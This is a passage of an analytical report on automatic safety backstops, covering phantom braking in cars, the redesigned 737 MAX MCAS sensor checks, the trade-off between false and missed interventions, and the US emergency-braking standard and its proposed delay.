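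The Honda figures may show the same effect. When the first stage of the investigation opened in March 2024, NHTSA had 46 complaints, including three reports of crashes or fires, according to Claims Journal (2024). Ten months later the agency had 106 complaints but still three crashes. Drivers who have crashed have a strong reason to complain unprompted, so publicity would mainly add complaints from drivers who had been frightened but had not crashed.

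Complaint counts are also hard to compare without a suitable denominator. Honda had about 1.6 reports per thousand vehicles and Hyundai had 0.9, but this does not show that the Hondas were worse, because some of them had been on the road for about six years when NHTSA counted the reports, while the Hyundai reports cover only 18 months. Dividing by the distance driven would give a better comparison, and dividing by the number of times the brakes had activated would be better still. Complaints also reveal only some of a system's false activations and do not show how many crashes it prevented.

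The Tesla total is especially hard to compare with the others. The Honda and Daimler totals count each vehicle once. Tesla's does not appear to, because the same table separately lists 3,547 unique vehicles. NHTSA does not explain which of the reports that 3,547 covers. If it covers most of them, the average car in the data produced about seven reports, which would mean a much smaller group of owners had a recurring problem.

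Some of the braking that drivers complain about was probably justified. Emergency braking exists for drivers who have not noticed a danger. If the car ahead slows while a driver is looking at a road sign, then speeds up before the driver looks back, the driver will honestly report that their car braked for nothing. Hyundai's early braking is even harder to classify. The vehicle ahead was real, so whether the intervention was false depends on whether the driver would have reacted in time, which neither the driver nor the software can determine for certain.

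The count can also be too low, because many drivers never report anything, particularly if a dealer has told them that the behavior is normal. False activations could easily far outnumber complaints, even though some complaints are about braking that was warranted.

### The French inquiry

In France, the official inquiry followed the publicity. In April 2025, according to Daubié, a car on the A40 motorway went from 130 km/h to a stop within seconds, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’* describes what appears to be the same crash. The driver, Ms Peyrache, recalled a clear day with no cars ahead or alongside.

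Police asked for a technical examination of the car, but the prosecutor's office declined because nobody had died. Peyrache then appealed for other drivers to come forward and received more than 600 responses. The complaints involved more than one make of car, but the responses can't show how common phantom braking is, because Peyrache had asked specifically for cases of it.

The SSMVM, a French authority, is running the inquiry. Since 2020 it has checked vehicles already on the road, and it can impose corrective measures on manufacturers. Its technical investigations began in August 2025, according to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, a trade press report. They cover software failures, badly calibrated sensors, and weather that might disturb the sensors' signals. Drivers could at first report incidents by email, and the ministry later added the online questionnaire.

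The questionnaire should produce better evidence than an ordinary complaint form. It covers the speed before and after the braking, how long the braking lasted, whether there was a warning, and what the driver did to regain control. Owners can also provide video and say whether they would let the SSMVM examine the car. Drivers can agree to let the authority pass their answers and their vehicle's identification number to the manufacturer. Engineers could then match a driver's account with the car's records, which owners cannot normally read. The answers cannot show how many French cars have never braked without cause.

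Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) reported a group action by drivers before the court in Aix-en-Provence on 30 June. The next day, The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’* reported that there were eleven complainants and published accounts from some of them and from other drivers. The manufacturers have disputed that there is a defect.

Marie-Christine Pereira said that her 2020 Ford Focus stopped abruptly at about 100 km/h and veered toward the safety barrier. Her insurer held her responsible for the crash. Virginie Banette's Dacia had been braking unexpectedly for months before it stopped completely, with all its warning lights on, at the exit of a roundabout. She still drives it because she is paying for the lease, but she switches off the emergency braking before every journey. Whatever caused the fault, switching off the system also removes its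 protection against real collisions.

Lionel Cohen, who is not identified as one of the eleven, reported that a new Cupra Formentor came to a full stop on the motorway twice within about a week. The horn sounded, the seat belt tightened, the windows closed, and he could not steer. The second time, he said, the car crossed all three lanes and ended up sideways. Nobody found a fault code or a recorded event in the car. The missing fault code proves little, since a system that misinterprets good sensor data may have no broken part to record. It is stranger that nobody found a record of any event, given how much of the car had apparently reacted.

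These incidents differ from the Tesla reports, in which the cars slowed briefly and stayed in their lanes. Emergency braking alone would not normally send a car across three lanes. A member of an online group for affected drivers, whose Skoda also swerved and stopped, said it had behaved as if its anti-lock brakes (ABS) had activated. The questionnaire includes questions about ABS repairs and fault warnings, so investigators seem to be considering causes outside the emergency braking system. Some of what drivers call phantom braking may be a failure in the brakes or their electronics, which better obstacle detection would not prevent.

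The SSMVM does not appear to have published any findings. On 1 September 2026 a French drivers' association, the Ligue de Défense des Conducteurs, criticized the government for responding too slowly as the reports multiplied, according to Breizh-Info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026).

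## Checking the sensors before acting

MCAS pushed the nose down on Lion Air flight 610 because it relied on one sensor, whose reading was about 21 degrees too high. A plausibility check, which tests whether a reading is believable before the machine acts on it, could have prevented this. The simplest check compares two sensors that measure the same thing. Boeing added one to MCAS after the accidents, so a 21-degree error in one sensor would now turn MCAS off. But comparing sensors does not help much when both are wrong in the same way.

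### Missing readings and wrong readings

An angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 has a small vane that lines up with the airflow. A circuit carries the vane's position to an air data computer on the same side of the aircraft. That computer sends the angle to the flight control computers and labels it valid if the circuit is working.

The FAA's 2020 review of the aircraft distinguishes failures the air data computer can detect from those it can't. If a wire breaks, the computer detects the electrical fault and no longer marks the data as valid. The review calls this "detected failed". If the vane is bent or badly calibrated, the circuit still works, so the computer sends out a wrong angle marked as valid. The review calls this "valid erroneous" data.

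The Lion Air aircraft had both kinds of failure within a few days, first a broken wire in its original left sensor and then a wrong angle from the replacement. The FAA's final rule on the MAX, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), confirms that both MAX accidents involved undetected failures.

Only undetected sensor failures mislead an automatic override. A system that gets no reading can use another sensor or do nothing, but a wrong reading can appear to justify overriding the operator.

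Physical damage can also produce the high reading that triggers MCAS. According to the FAA, if the sensor's vane snaps off, a counterweight inside falls and the sensor reads high.

### How the redesigned MCAS compares two vanes

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both sensors, not just the one on its own side, and processes them as follows:

1. If one reading is marked invalid, the computer uses the other one alone and skips the next two steps.
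2. If both are valid, a **split-vane monitor** compares them once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer turns off MCAS and the speed trim function for the rest of the flight.
3. If the readings are close enough, the computer applies **middle-value selection**. It takes the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result, which starts at zero, and keeps the middle one of the three.
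4. MCAS acts only if the selected angle goes from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and the pilot is flying manually.

Suppose the true angle is 4 degrees and the left sensor reads 21 degrees too high, as on flight 610. The computer receives readings of 25 and 4 degrees, which differ by far more than 5.5 degrees, so MCAS turns off. The two readings don't show which vane is wrong, but the computer can turn MCAS off without that information.

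Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because healthy vanes can give different readings. The sensors have mechanical and electrical tolerances, and the airflow can briefly differ between the two sides of the fuselage. A much smaller limit would turn MCAS off on healthy aircraft, and a much larger one would miss serious errors. The difference must also last for a set time, so that a momentary one doesn't disable MCAS for hours. The FAA's review does not say how long that time is.

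Middle-value selection handles errors too small for the monitor to catch. Boeing added it mainly for a faulty sensor whose reading swings up and down. If the right vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the left swings between 1 and 7, the two never differ by more than 3 degrees, so the monitor does nothing. An average of the two would swing between 2.5 and 5.5. The middle value settles at 4 and stays there, because the steady vane and the previous result are then both 4.

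A constant error is harder to remove. In the next example the right vane is accurate, the left reads 5 degrees too high, and the aircraft pitches up and then returns to level flight:

| Step | Right vane (accurate) | Left vane (5 degrees high) | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
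| 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The result follows the lower reading as it rises and the higher reading as it falls, so both vanes must read above the threshold before MCAS can act. If the threshold were 10 degrees, MCAS would act at step 3, when the true angle is 11, and not at step 2, when only the faulty vane reads above 10.

This rule protects well against a vane that reads too high, but it can make MCAS act late or not at all when a vane reads too low. If the left vane read 5 degrees low instead, the true angle would have to pass 15 degrees before both readings were above 10. When a member of the public raised the problem of a constant error, the FAA answered that it had tested offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found the design safe.

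Step 4 would have helped on flight 610 even without a second sensor. MCAS acted in the same second that the flaps finished retracting for the last time, so the faulty reading must already have been above the threshold. Under the new rule, a reading that is already high when the flaps finish retracting doesn't count as a rise, so MCAS would have stayed inactive unless the reading dropped below the threshold and then rose above it again.

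### When two readings agree and are both wrong

Suppose the true angle of attack is 4 degrees, but both vanes move to wrong positions in flight and read 20 and 22. The readings differ by only 2 degrees, so the monitor detects no fault. The middle value rises to 20, and MCAS pushes the nose down.

The FAA considers it very unlikely that two failed vanes would trigger MCAS. If birds damaged one vane and then the other, the first failure would have turned MCAS off. Both vanes would have to fail at almost the same moment and end up at similar angles. Even then, MCAS would issue only one command, and the FAA found in testing that pilots could control it with the column, the trim switches or both.

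The argument about timing is convincing for birds but weaker for causes that affect both vanes equally, such as ice. In August 2026 the FAA proposed a fix for certain older 737s whose vanes can freeze (AVweb, *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*, 2026). The proposal followed false stall warnings on MD-90 airliners, which use related sensors. Some of those sensors did not produce enough heat to stop ice from forming around the vane.

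The MD-90 warnings came as the aircraft accelerated to cruising speed at the top of the climb. A vane that freezes during a climb keeps reporting the angle of attack from the climb. That angle may have been normal then, but an aircraft needs a smaller angle of attack as it speeds up, and a warning system may also lower its limit as speed increases. Two vanes that froze at similar angles would agree with each other, and neither would have shown a sudden jump that a computer could detect.

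Comparing an aircraft's two sensors might also miss an error if a repair shop had miscalibrated both in the same way.

Adding more computers doesn't solve this either. The redesign also has the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands, and a total of one second of disagreement is enough to block the faulty computer. The standby computer uses the same data as the one in charge, so any difference must come from the computers themselves. This is a sensible way to find a broken computer, but two healthy computers given the same wrong angle will produce the same wrong command.

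### Running on one sensor again

After a detected failure, MCAS keeps running on the one remaining sensor. This sounds like the original flaw, and several organizations objected to this design, including the British Airline Pilots Association and Turkey's aviation authority.

The FAA accepted the design because a dangerous outcome would require two separate failures on the same flight. One sensor would have to fail in a way the computer detects, and then the other in a way it doesn't. The FAA calls this combination "extremely improbable" and adds that MCAS would again issue only one command. FAA engineers and pilots tested the scenario and found that it met the safety standards. The benefit is that the aircraft keeps both MCAS and speed trim after a simple wiring fault.

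Some invented numbers show how much this argument depends on the failures being independent. Suppose each sensor has one detected failure and one undetected failure per 100,000 flight hours. On a two-hour flight, the chance that either sensor has a detected failure is about 1 in 25,000. An average of one hour of flight then remains, and the chance that the other sensor has an undetected failure in that hour is 1 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 2.5 billion.

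If one in every hundred detected failures had a cause, such as a flock of birds, that also gave the other sensor a false reading, the combination would happen about once in 2.5 million flights, a thousand times as often. The limit on what MCAS can do would then matter much more.

The FAA says the aircraft is safe without MCAS, which is why MCAS may turn off when the vanes disagree. By the same reasoning, MCAS could also turn off after a detected failure, so the FAA's position is somewhat inconsistent. Keeping MCAS on is still defensible because MCAS and speed trim make the aircraft easier to fly correctly, though it can land safely without them. On flights with a wiring fault, keeping MCAS on brings a small benefit and a very small risk.

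### Two sensors or three

With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong. With three, it can use **voting**, in which it rejects the reading that differs from the other two and keeps operating. For example, if the readings are 4, 5 and 25, it rejects the 25.

Many people who commented on the FAA's proposed rule, including the families of those who died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, wanted a third reading. The FAA replied that a function must keep working after any single failure only if the aircraft can't fly safely without it. Otherwise, the function may simply turn off. For instance, an airliner with two engines must be able to land on one, but a 737 MAX can land without MCAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about MCAS, based on the agency's own flight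 tests.

The answer is sound for MCAS and gives a useful rule for other backstops. Two sensors are enough for a system that can safely switch off, but one that must keep working needs a way to continue when they disagree, usually a third source.

Voting can also fail, because it assumes that most of the sensors are right. Suppose two of three vanes freeze at 5 degrees while the true angle rises to 14 degrees. The readings are 5, 5 and 14, and the computer rejects the only correct one. A two-sensor system comparing one frozen vane with the good one would detect a difference of 9 degrees and turn off. In this case the third sensor makes the system worse, because it creates a false majority that keeps the system running.

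If sensor failures are independent and equally likely, a system that votes among three sensors is about three times as likely as a two-sensor system to have two bad sensors at once, because three sensors form three pairs and two form only one. The two bad sensors can win the vote only if they are wrong by similar amounts, which is unlikely by chance but quite likely if their failures share a cause.

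A third source is more useful if it works differently from the other two. A computer can estimate the angle of attack without a vane, which engineers call a synthetic angle of attack. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of the climb. If the nose is 8 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 4 degrees, the angle of attack is about 4 degrees. Two vanes that both read 25 degrees would look wrong even though they agree. The estimate is less direct than a vane measurement, and gusts and turns complicate it, but ice on the vanes doesn't affect it unless the estimate uses air data that depends on them.

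### Europe's request for another source

According to Aviation Week's *Should Boeing Install A Third Angle Of Attack Sensor On The MAX?*, EASA wanted more than a comparison of two vanes and argued for a third, synthetic angle-of-attack sensor. This would bring the MAX closer to the Airbus A320 family, which has three physical sensors. EASA was willing to let the MAX return to service without the third sensor and require it later.

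FlightGlobal reported that EASA also asked Boeing to consider a third physical sensor. Boeing studied the idea and decided against it. The 737 sends its vane signals to several independent computers, as older models did, so adding a sensor would have required extensive engineering. EASA accepted that there was "no formal requirement" for one and agreed to an improved system that still uses two vanes. Boeing was to install the new system in the 737-10, the largest MAX, from the start of production and later fit it to MAX aircraft already in service.

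Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains how the new system works. Five software monitors check whether each vane behaves as it should at particular moments in a flight. Boeing describes three of the situations:

- As the aircraft lifts off, the vane should briefly rotate to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed after takeoff, the vane should read close to zero.
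- After a bird strike, a vane can jump to a very high angle and its heater can lose current at the same time.

These tests detect vane failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. If a vane fails one, the software blocks its data or replaces it with a default value.

These monitors can catch errors that comparing the two vanes would miss, because they also test each vane against the physics of flight. If both vanes read 21 degrees too high, they would still agree, but neither would read close to zero after takeoff. However, a vane that freezes at a normal angle late in the climb would pass both takeoff tests. Boeing does not describe two of the monitors, so it is unclear whether either would catch this failure.

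Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is strong evidence about common failures but weaker evidence about rare ones, such as two vanes failing together, which may not appear even in millions of flights. Boeing's account also omits how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane.

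The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). This started two deadlines under US law, described in an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025). New MAX aircraft must have a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" or an equivalent within one year, and those already in service must have one within three. Some aircraft already in service may therefore fly with only the 2020 checks until October 2029.

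Canada expected to approve the 737-10 within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, 3 December 2026). European approval was also pending, and Boeing was aiming to get it within months (Ostrower, *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"*).

### Cameras and radar

Cars with both a camera and a radar can also check one sensor against the other, although the two measure different things. In one common method of combining them, which engineers call sensor fusion, each sensor produces a list of objects, and the software looks for pairs that match in direction, distance and movement. A radar echo that lines up with a car in the camera image probably comes from a car, while one with no matching object may come from a steel plate in the road.

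MCAS now shuts down for the rest of the flight when its sensors disagree. A car's automatic braking can't do the same, because cameras and radars constantly disagree for harmless reasons and the system would rarely be on. The software has to decide each time whether one sensor's reading is enough to act on.

The safest rule against phantom braking is that both sensors must agree before the car brakes. Suppose the camera misses 2% of real hazards and the radar misses 5%. The camera also mistakes one harmless scene in 1,000 for a hazard, and the radar one in 200. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two sensors make their mistakes independently:

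| Rule for braking | Missed, per 1,000 real hazards | False, per 200,000 harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20 | 200 |
| Radar alone | 50 | 1,000 |
| Both must agree | 69 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1,199 |

Requiring agreement almost eliminates false activations, but the car misses more hazards than it would with either sensor alone, because it misses any hazard that either sensor misses. The redesigned MCAS likewise fails to activate when one vane reads too low. This matters less than in a car, because a 737 MAX can land safely without MCAS, while a driver who is looking away from the road may have nothing but automatic braking to prevent a crash.

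Real sensors' errors are not independent. A bridge can return a radar echo that resembles a stopped truck and also cast a shadow that resembles an object in the camera image. Both sensors then report a false obstacle in the same place, so requiring them to agree prevents fewer false alarms than the table suggests. Sensors can also miss the same hazard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, who is hard to detect on camera and reflects radar weakly. The agreement rule misses a hazard whenever either sensor does, so shared misses reduce its total, from 69 per 1,000 with no correlation to 50 with complete overlap.

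Fusing a camera with a radar still has an advantage over using two identical vanes, because the camera and radar share fewer weaknesses. A low sun can blind a camera but doesn't affect a radar, and a steel plate that reflects radar strongly may look like plain road in a camera image.

Tesla gave up this cross-check in mid-2021, when it switched from combined radar and camera data to cameras alone. Removing the radar could have caused more phantom braking if the software had been using it to reject shadows, or less if the radar's own false echoes had been causing the braking.

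NHTSA's closing document on the Tesla investigation slightly supports the first possibility. It says some behavior in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the change. The rise in complaints that prompted the investigation began in November 2021, a few months after the change. The timing fits, but publicity was also prompting complaints during those months.

A comparison between similar cars would be more convincing. The cars that NHTSA investigated should include some built with radar and some built without it. If the cars without radar had braked without cause more often per mile while running the same software, that would be good evidence that removing the radar mattered. NHTSA's document gives no such comparison.

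If removing the radar caused some of the braking, Tesla's later software updates may have compensated by processing the camera images better. The investigation was about unwanted braking, so it can't show whether the cars without radar also missed more real obstacles.

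## Weighing false interventions against missed ones

A car that brakes only when its camera and radar agree will rarely brake for nothing, but it will miss more real hazards. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. With any given set of sensors, though, the designer has to decide how likely a crash must be before the car brakes.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm that acting avoids if it is real, and *C* the harm that acting causes if it is not. On average, acting does more good than harm when

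*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the machine should intervene when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a crash is 19 times as harmful as an episode of phantom braking, the car should brake whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 20. If the two are equally harmful, it should brake only when a crash is more likely than not.

For a backstop, a danger is "real" only if it will cause harm unless the machine acts. A stopped truck is a real obstacle, but if the driver has seen it and is about to brake, automatic braking would not prevent a crash. So *p* depends on the driver as well as the road.

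The rule sets very different thresholds for MCAS and emergency braking. According to the FAA, the 737 MAX is safe without MCAS, so *B* is small. A false activation of the original MCAS could destroy the aircraft, so *C* was enormous. If *C* is 1,000 times *B*, the probability that intervention is needed must be at least 99.9%, and a single vane cannot justify that much confidence. With emergency braking, *B* is a crash and *C* is usually a fright, so a much lower threshold makes sense.

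*C* also changes from moment to moment. Hard braking on an empty road does little harm, but the same braking with a truck close behind could kill someone. A car that can't detect the traffic behind it has to use an average value of *C*.

Some people will object that a crash the machine causes is worse than one it fails to prevent, even if the injuries are the same. A larger *C* can account for this, but the formula can't be used to determine how much larger *C* should be.

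### An accurate detector that is usually wrong

Because emergencies are rare, even a very good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 scenes a car evaluates is a real emergency, and that the detector catches 99% of emergencies and correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless scenes. It would raise about ten false alarms for every emergency it caught.

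In a million scenes there are 100 emergencies, and the car brakes for 99 of them. It also brakes for about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless scenes. The detector classifies 99.9% of scenes correctly, but the driver notices it only when the car brakes, and only 9% of those roughly 1,100 activations are warranted.

Automatic braking can be worthwhile even when most activations are false. If a crash is 19 times as harmful as a false activation, the system does more good than harm as long as more than 5% of activations are warranted, so 9% is enough. If a crash is only five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 17%, and the system does more harm than good. For most activations to be warranted, the detector would have to mistake fewer than about one harmless scene in 10,000 for an emergency, which is about how often real emergencies occur.

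The rarity of real hazards also affects the choice between requiring two sensors to agree and letting either one trigger the brakes. Suppose the camera and radar have the same invented error rates as before, but there are 10 million harmless scenes for every 1,000 real hazards. If both sensors must agree, the car misses 69 hazards and brakes falsely 50 times. If either is enough, it misses one hazard and brakes falsely almost 60,000 times. The more sensitive rule therefore causes about 880 more false activations for each additional crash it prevents, so it is worth using only if a crash is at least 880 times as harmful as a false activation.

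The formula treats each activation separately, but drivers remember earlier ones. After ten false activations, a driver may switch the system off, if the car allows it, and the system then can't intervene when it is needed. A full estimate of *C* should include this lost protection.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting gives the system more camera images and radar echoes, and gives the driver more time to react. If the danger is real, *p* usually rises, but *B* falls because the car is getting closer to it.

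Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h and can brake hard, at 8 meters per second squared. To stop in time, it must start braking by the time it is 1.4 seconds from collision at its current speed. If it waits until 1 second, it hits the vehicle at about 42 km/h, and if it waits until 0.6 seconds, at about 60 km/h.

The driver might also steer around the obstacle. Moving two meters sideways takes about 0.9 seconds in a hard swerve, whatever the car's speed. At 40 km/h the car can stop in time if it brakes 0.7 seconds before impact, so the system can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve. At 80 km/h it has to brake half a second before that point, when an attentive driver may still be about to steer. On these assumptions, the last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve coincide at a little over 50 km/h. Above that speed, a system that avoids every collision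 will sometimes brake for drivers who didn't need it.

Manufacturers reduce this problem by having the car warn the driver before it brakes. A false warning does little harm, so the car can warn while *p* is still low. The driver's response is then useful evidence, because an attentive driver will brake, steer or lift off the accelerator, while one who does nothing has probably not seen the danger. This works only if there is time for a warning, and there may not be if a child steps out from behind a parked car.

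### What emergency braking prevents

The best available estimate is that vehicles with automatic emergency braking have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made this estimate in 2020, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites it. In 2022, IIHS estimated a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

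For comparison, NHTSA's investigations of emergency braking in Nissan, General Motors, Honda and Hyundai vehicles cover about 1.3 million vehicles and 25 reported crashes. Suppose that without automatic braking, one in 200 of those vehicles would run into the vehicle ahead each year (another invented number). If automatic braking halves that rate, it prevents about 3,300 crashes a year. Even if only one in a hundred crashes caused by false braking was reported to NHTSA, the total would be 2,500 over several years.

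So emergency braking is very probably worth having, even in models that brake falsely more often than they should. But this compares having the system with not having it, while designers and regulators mostly have to decide whether to make an existing system more sensitive. Preventing the first half of the preventable crashes may add very few false activations, while preventing the last few percent may add a great many, and we can't tell from an average reduction of 50% where that change happens.

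### What the American standard tests

For ten years the United States relied on a voluntary agreement, made in 2016, in which twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. A car met the agreement's low standard if it could slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. At those speeds a system can wait until a crash is almost certain before braking. But NHTSA found that the vast majority of crashes involving death, injury or property damage happen above 25 mph.

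The mandatory rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. The text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds and requires them to avoid any contact in these track tests:

- **Vehicle ahead.** The car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h with the brake pedal pressed too lightly to stop in time. Other tests use a slower vehicle and one that is braking.
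- **Pedestrian.** The car approaches a mannequin that is crossing the road, standing in it or walking along it, at up to 65 km/h. Some of these tests also take place in the dark, and in one a child-sized mannequin emerges from behind parked cars.

In the fastest tests, pressing the brake pedal makes it easier to determine whether automatic braking is needed, because a driver who is already braking has probably seen a danger too. The standard also requires a warning before automatic braking for a vehicle ahead, unless adaptive cruise control is on. For pedestrians, the car must warn and brake, but the warning doesn't have to come first.

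Two tests check for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 meters apart. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's braking would produce.

A deceleration of 0.25 g slows a car by about 5.5 mph every second, so the limit still allows noticeable braking. A car that loses 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of what Tesla drivers reported, averages about 0.15 g and could pass.

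The test conditions also exclude several things that investigators suspect cause phantom braking. The car may not pass under a bridge or an overhead sign or drive toward a low sun, and the route is straight, dry and clear of other objects. These conditions make the results repeatable, and they apply to the collision tests too. But the collision tests cover the most common kinds of crash, whereas a steel plate and a gap between parked cars are only two of the many harmless scenes that might make a car brake.

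This gives manufacturers more incentive to prevent missed braking than false braking. A car fails the standard if it touches the target in any of the many collision tests, but it can brake for a shadow on the highway and still pass. A manufacturer worried about failing would therefore set the threshold lower than the decision rule recommends. Recalls and lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to raise it, but only after the cars have been sold.

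### The industry's petitions

Carmakers made a similar argument. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the supplier Bosch among the companies that expected the rule's high test speeds and strict requirements to cause more mistaken braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, predicted a significant effect on false positives. These companies would save money under a weaker rule, which is a reason for caution, but they also know their own systems best.

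The petitioners asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that one vehicle had already met the performance requirements, that much of the fleet had improved quickly, and that the law lets the agency set standards that force companies to develop new technology. The Alliance answered the point about current vehicles by noting that IIHS had tested nothing above 70 km/h.

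A test that requires seven successes in seven runs is much harder to pass than one that requires only five. A car that avoids the target 95% of the time has a 99.6% chance of succeeding in at least five of seven runs, but only a 70% chance of succeeding in all seven. To have a 99% chance of succeeding in all seven, it can fail only about one run in 700. Manufacturers may well lower the braking threshold to reach that reliability.

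Still, NHTSA had good reason to refuse. A car that hit the target in 15% of runs, a poor result on a dry track with nothing else around, would pass the five-out-of-seven test more than 90% of the time.

NHTSA did make one change that affects false activations. The petitioners wanted it to define an "imminent" collision. The agency declined, saying the word has its plain meaning, but removed it from the performance test for vehicles ahead to make clear that the test does not evaluate when the brakes come on. A car can therefore pass by braking much earlier than it needs to, and early braking like this led to Hyundai's 2026 recall.

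Several companies also wanted the United States to move closer to UN Regulation 152, the international rule on emergency braking in cars. The Alliance and Nissan told NHTSA that they could comply sooner if it did, and Volkswagen and Porsche suggested accepting the UN rule during a transition. They seem to have found the UN rule much easier to meet. NHTSA kept its own performance tests but gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, about a year longer than it had first proposed.

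### The proposed delay to 2031

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) then challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The case is on hold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The road ahead for FMVSS 127*, and in March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA formally proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031 for large manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false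 braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers, objected the same day. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay" and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. The group also finds it strange that the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time to comply.

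The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that only slows the car by 10 mph at low speed counts as "some form" of emergency braking. The harm from delay is a stronger objection. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. If two model years of vehicles go without the improvement, roughly 720 more people would die over those vehicles' lifetimes. The true figure is probably lower, since some manufacturers will improve their systems anyway.

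NHTSA's test results show missed activations but provide no evidence about false ones. The best argument for delay is that a tight deadline gives manufacturers more reason to lower the braking threshold. A manufacturer whose cars keep hitting the test target could reduce both errors with better sensors and software. Lowering the threshold is quicker, but it prevents missed activations by allowing more false ones. However, a later deadline also weakens the pressure to improve, and NHTSA does not explain why it is now disappointed with progress it called significant in 2024. Without data on how often current cars brake falsely, it is hard to say whether two more years would increase or reduce deaths.

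### Can a track test limit a rate?

Ideally a regulator would set a maximum rate of false activations, such as one per million miles, but it can't enforce such a limit with a pass-or-fail track test.

If a car has probability *q* of braking falsely on each run over a steel plate, it passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So 30 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only a false-braking rate above about 10%. At a 10% rate, a car that meets one such plate every 1,000 miles would brake falsely 100 times per million miles on steel plates alone.

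By the same formula, a regulator could be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles only after the car had covered three million miles without a false activation. Each run over the plate starts five seconds away, or 111 meters, so three million miles would take about 43 million runs, which would test only the car's response to steel plates.

The track tests will catch an obvious fault, such as braking for steel plates every time or one time in three, and a manufacturer can't sell a car with such a fault. But they are poor at finding faults that appear once in thousands of miles, the kind most complaints about phantom braking describe.

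If 400,000 cars on the road each travel 10,000 miles a year, together they cover the missing three million miles in less than seven hours. The cars would have to record every activation, and someone would have to judge which ones were false. If a driver presses the accelerator to cancel the braking, that suggests the activation was false but doesn't prove it. The contents list of the 2024 rule on GovInfo includes a data storage requirement as an alternative to the false-activation tests, but the standard itself has no such requirement.

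Missed activations are easier to count than false ones because serious misses end in crashes, many of which police record. IIHS was able to compare crash rates with and without emergency braking, but nobody outside the manufacturers can make a similar comparison for false activations. Manufacturers could supply data on false activations in response to NHTSA's request, and they have 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment.

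## Limiting how far, how hard and how often the machine may act

Since no track test can show that false activations will be rare enough, designers also have to limit the harm each one can do. Limiting the machine's authority lowers *C*, the harm it causes by acting when there is no danger. If the limit is too tight, it also lowers *B*, because a car that can only brake gently will prevent fewer crashes.

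An automatic system needs separate limits on the size of each action, the number of actions and their cumulative effect. The original MCAS limited only the size of each action.

### Why a cap on each action is not enough

Suppose each action moves a control by *a*, and the operator moves it back by *r* before the next one. After *n* of these cycles, the control is *n*(*a* − *r*) from where it started. This distance stays at zero if the operator always restores the full amount, but if *r* is smaller than *a*, it grows with every cycle, and a cap on *a* only slows the growth.

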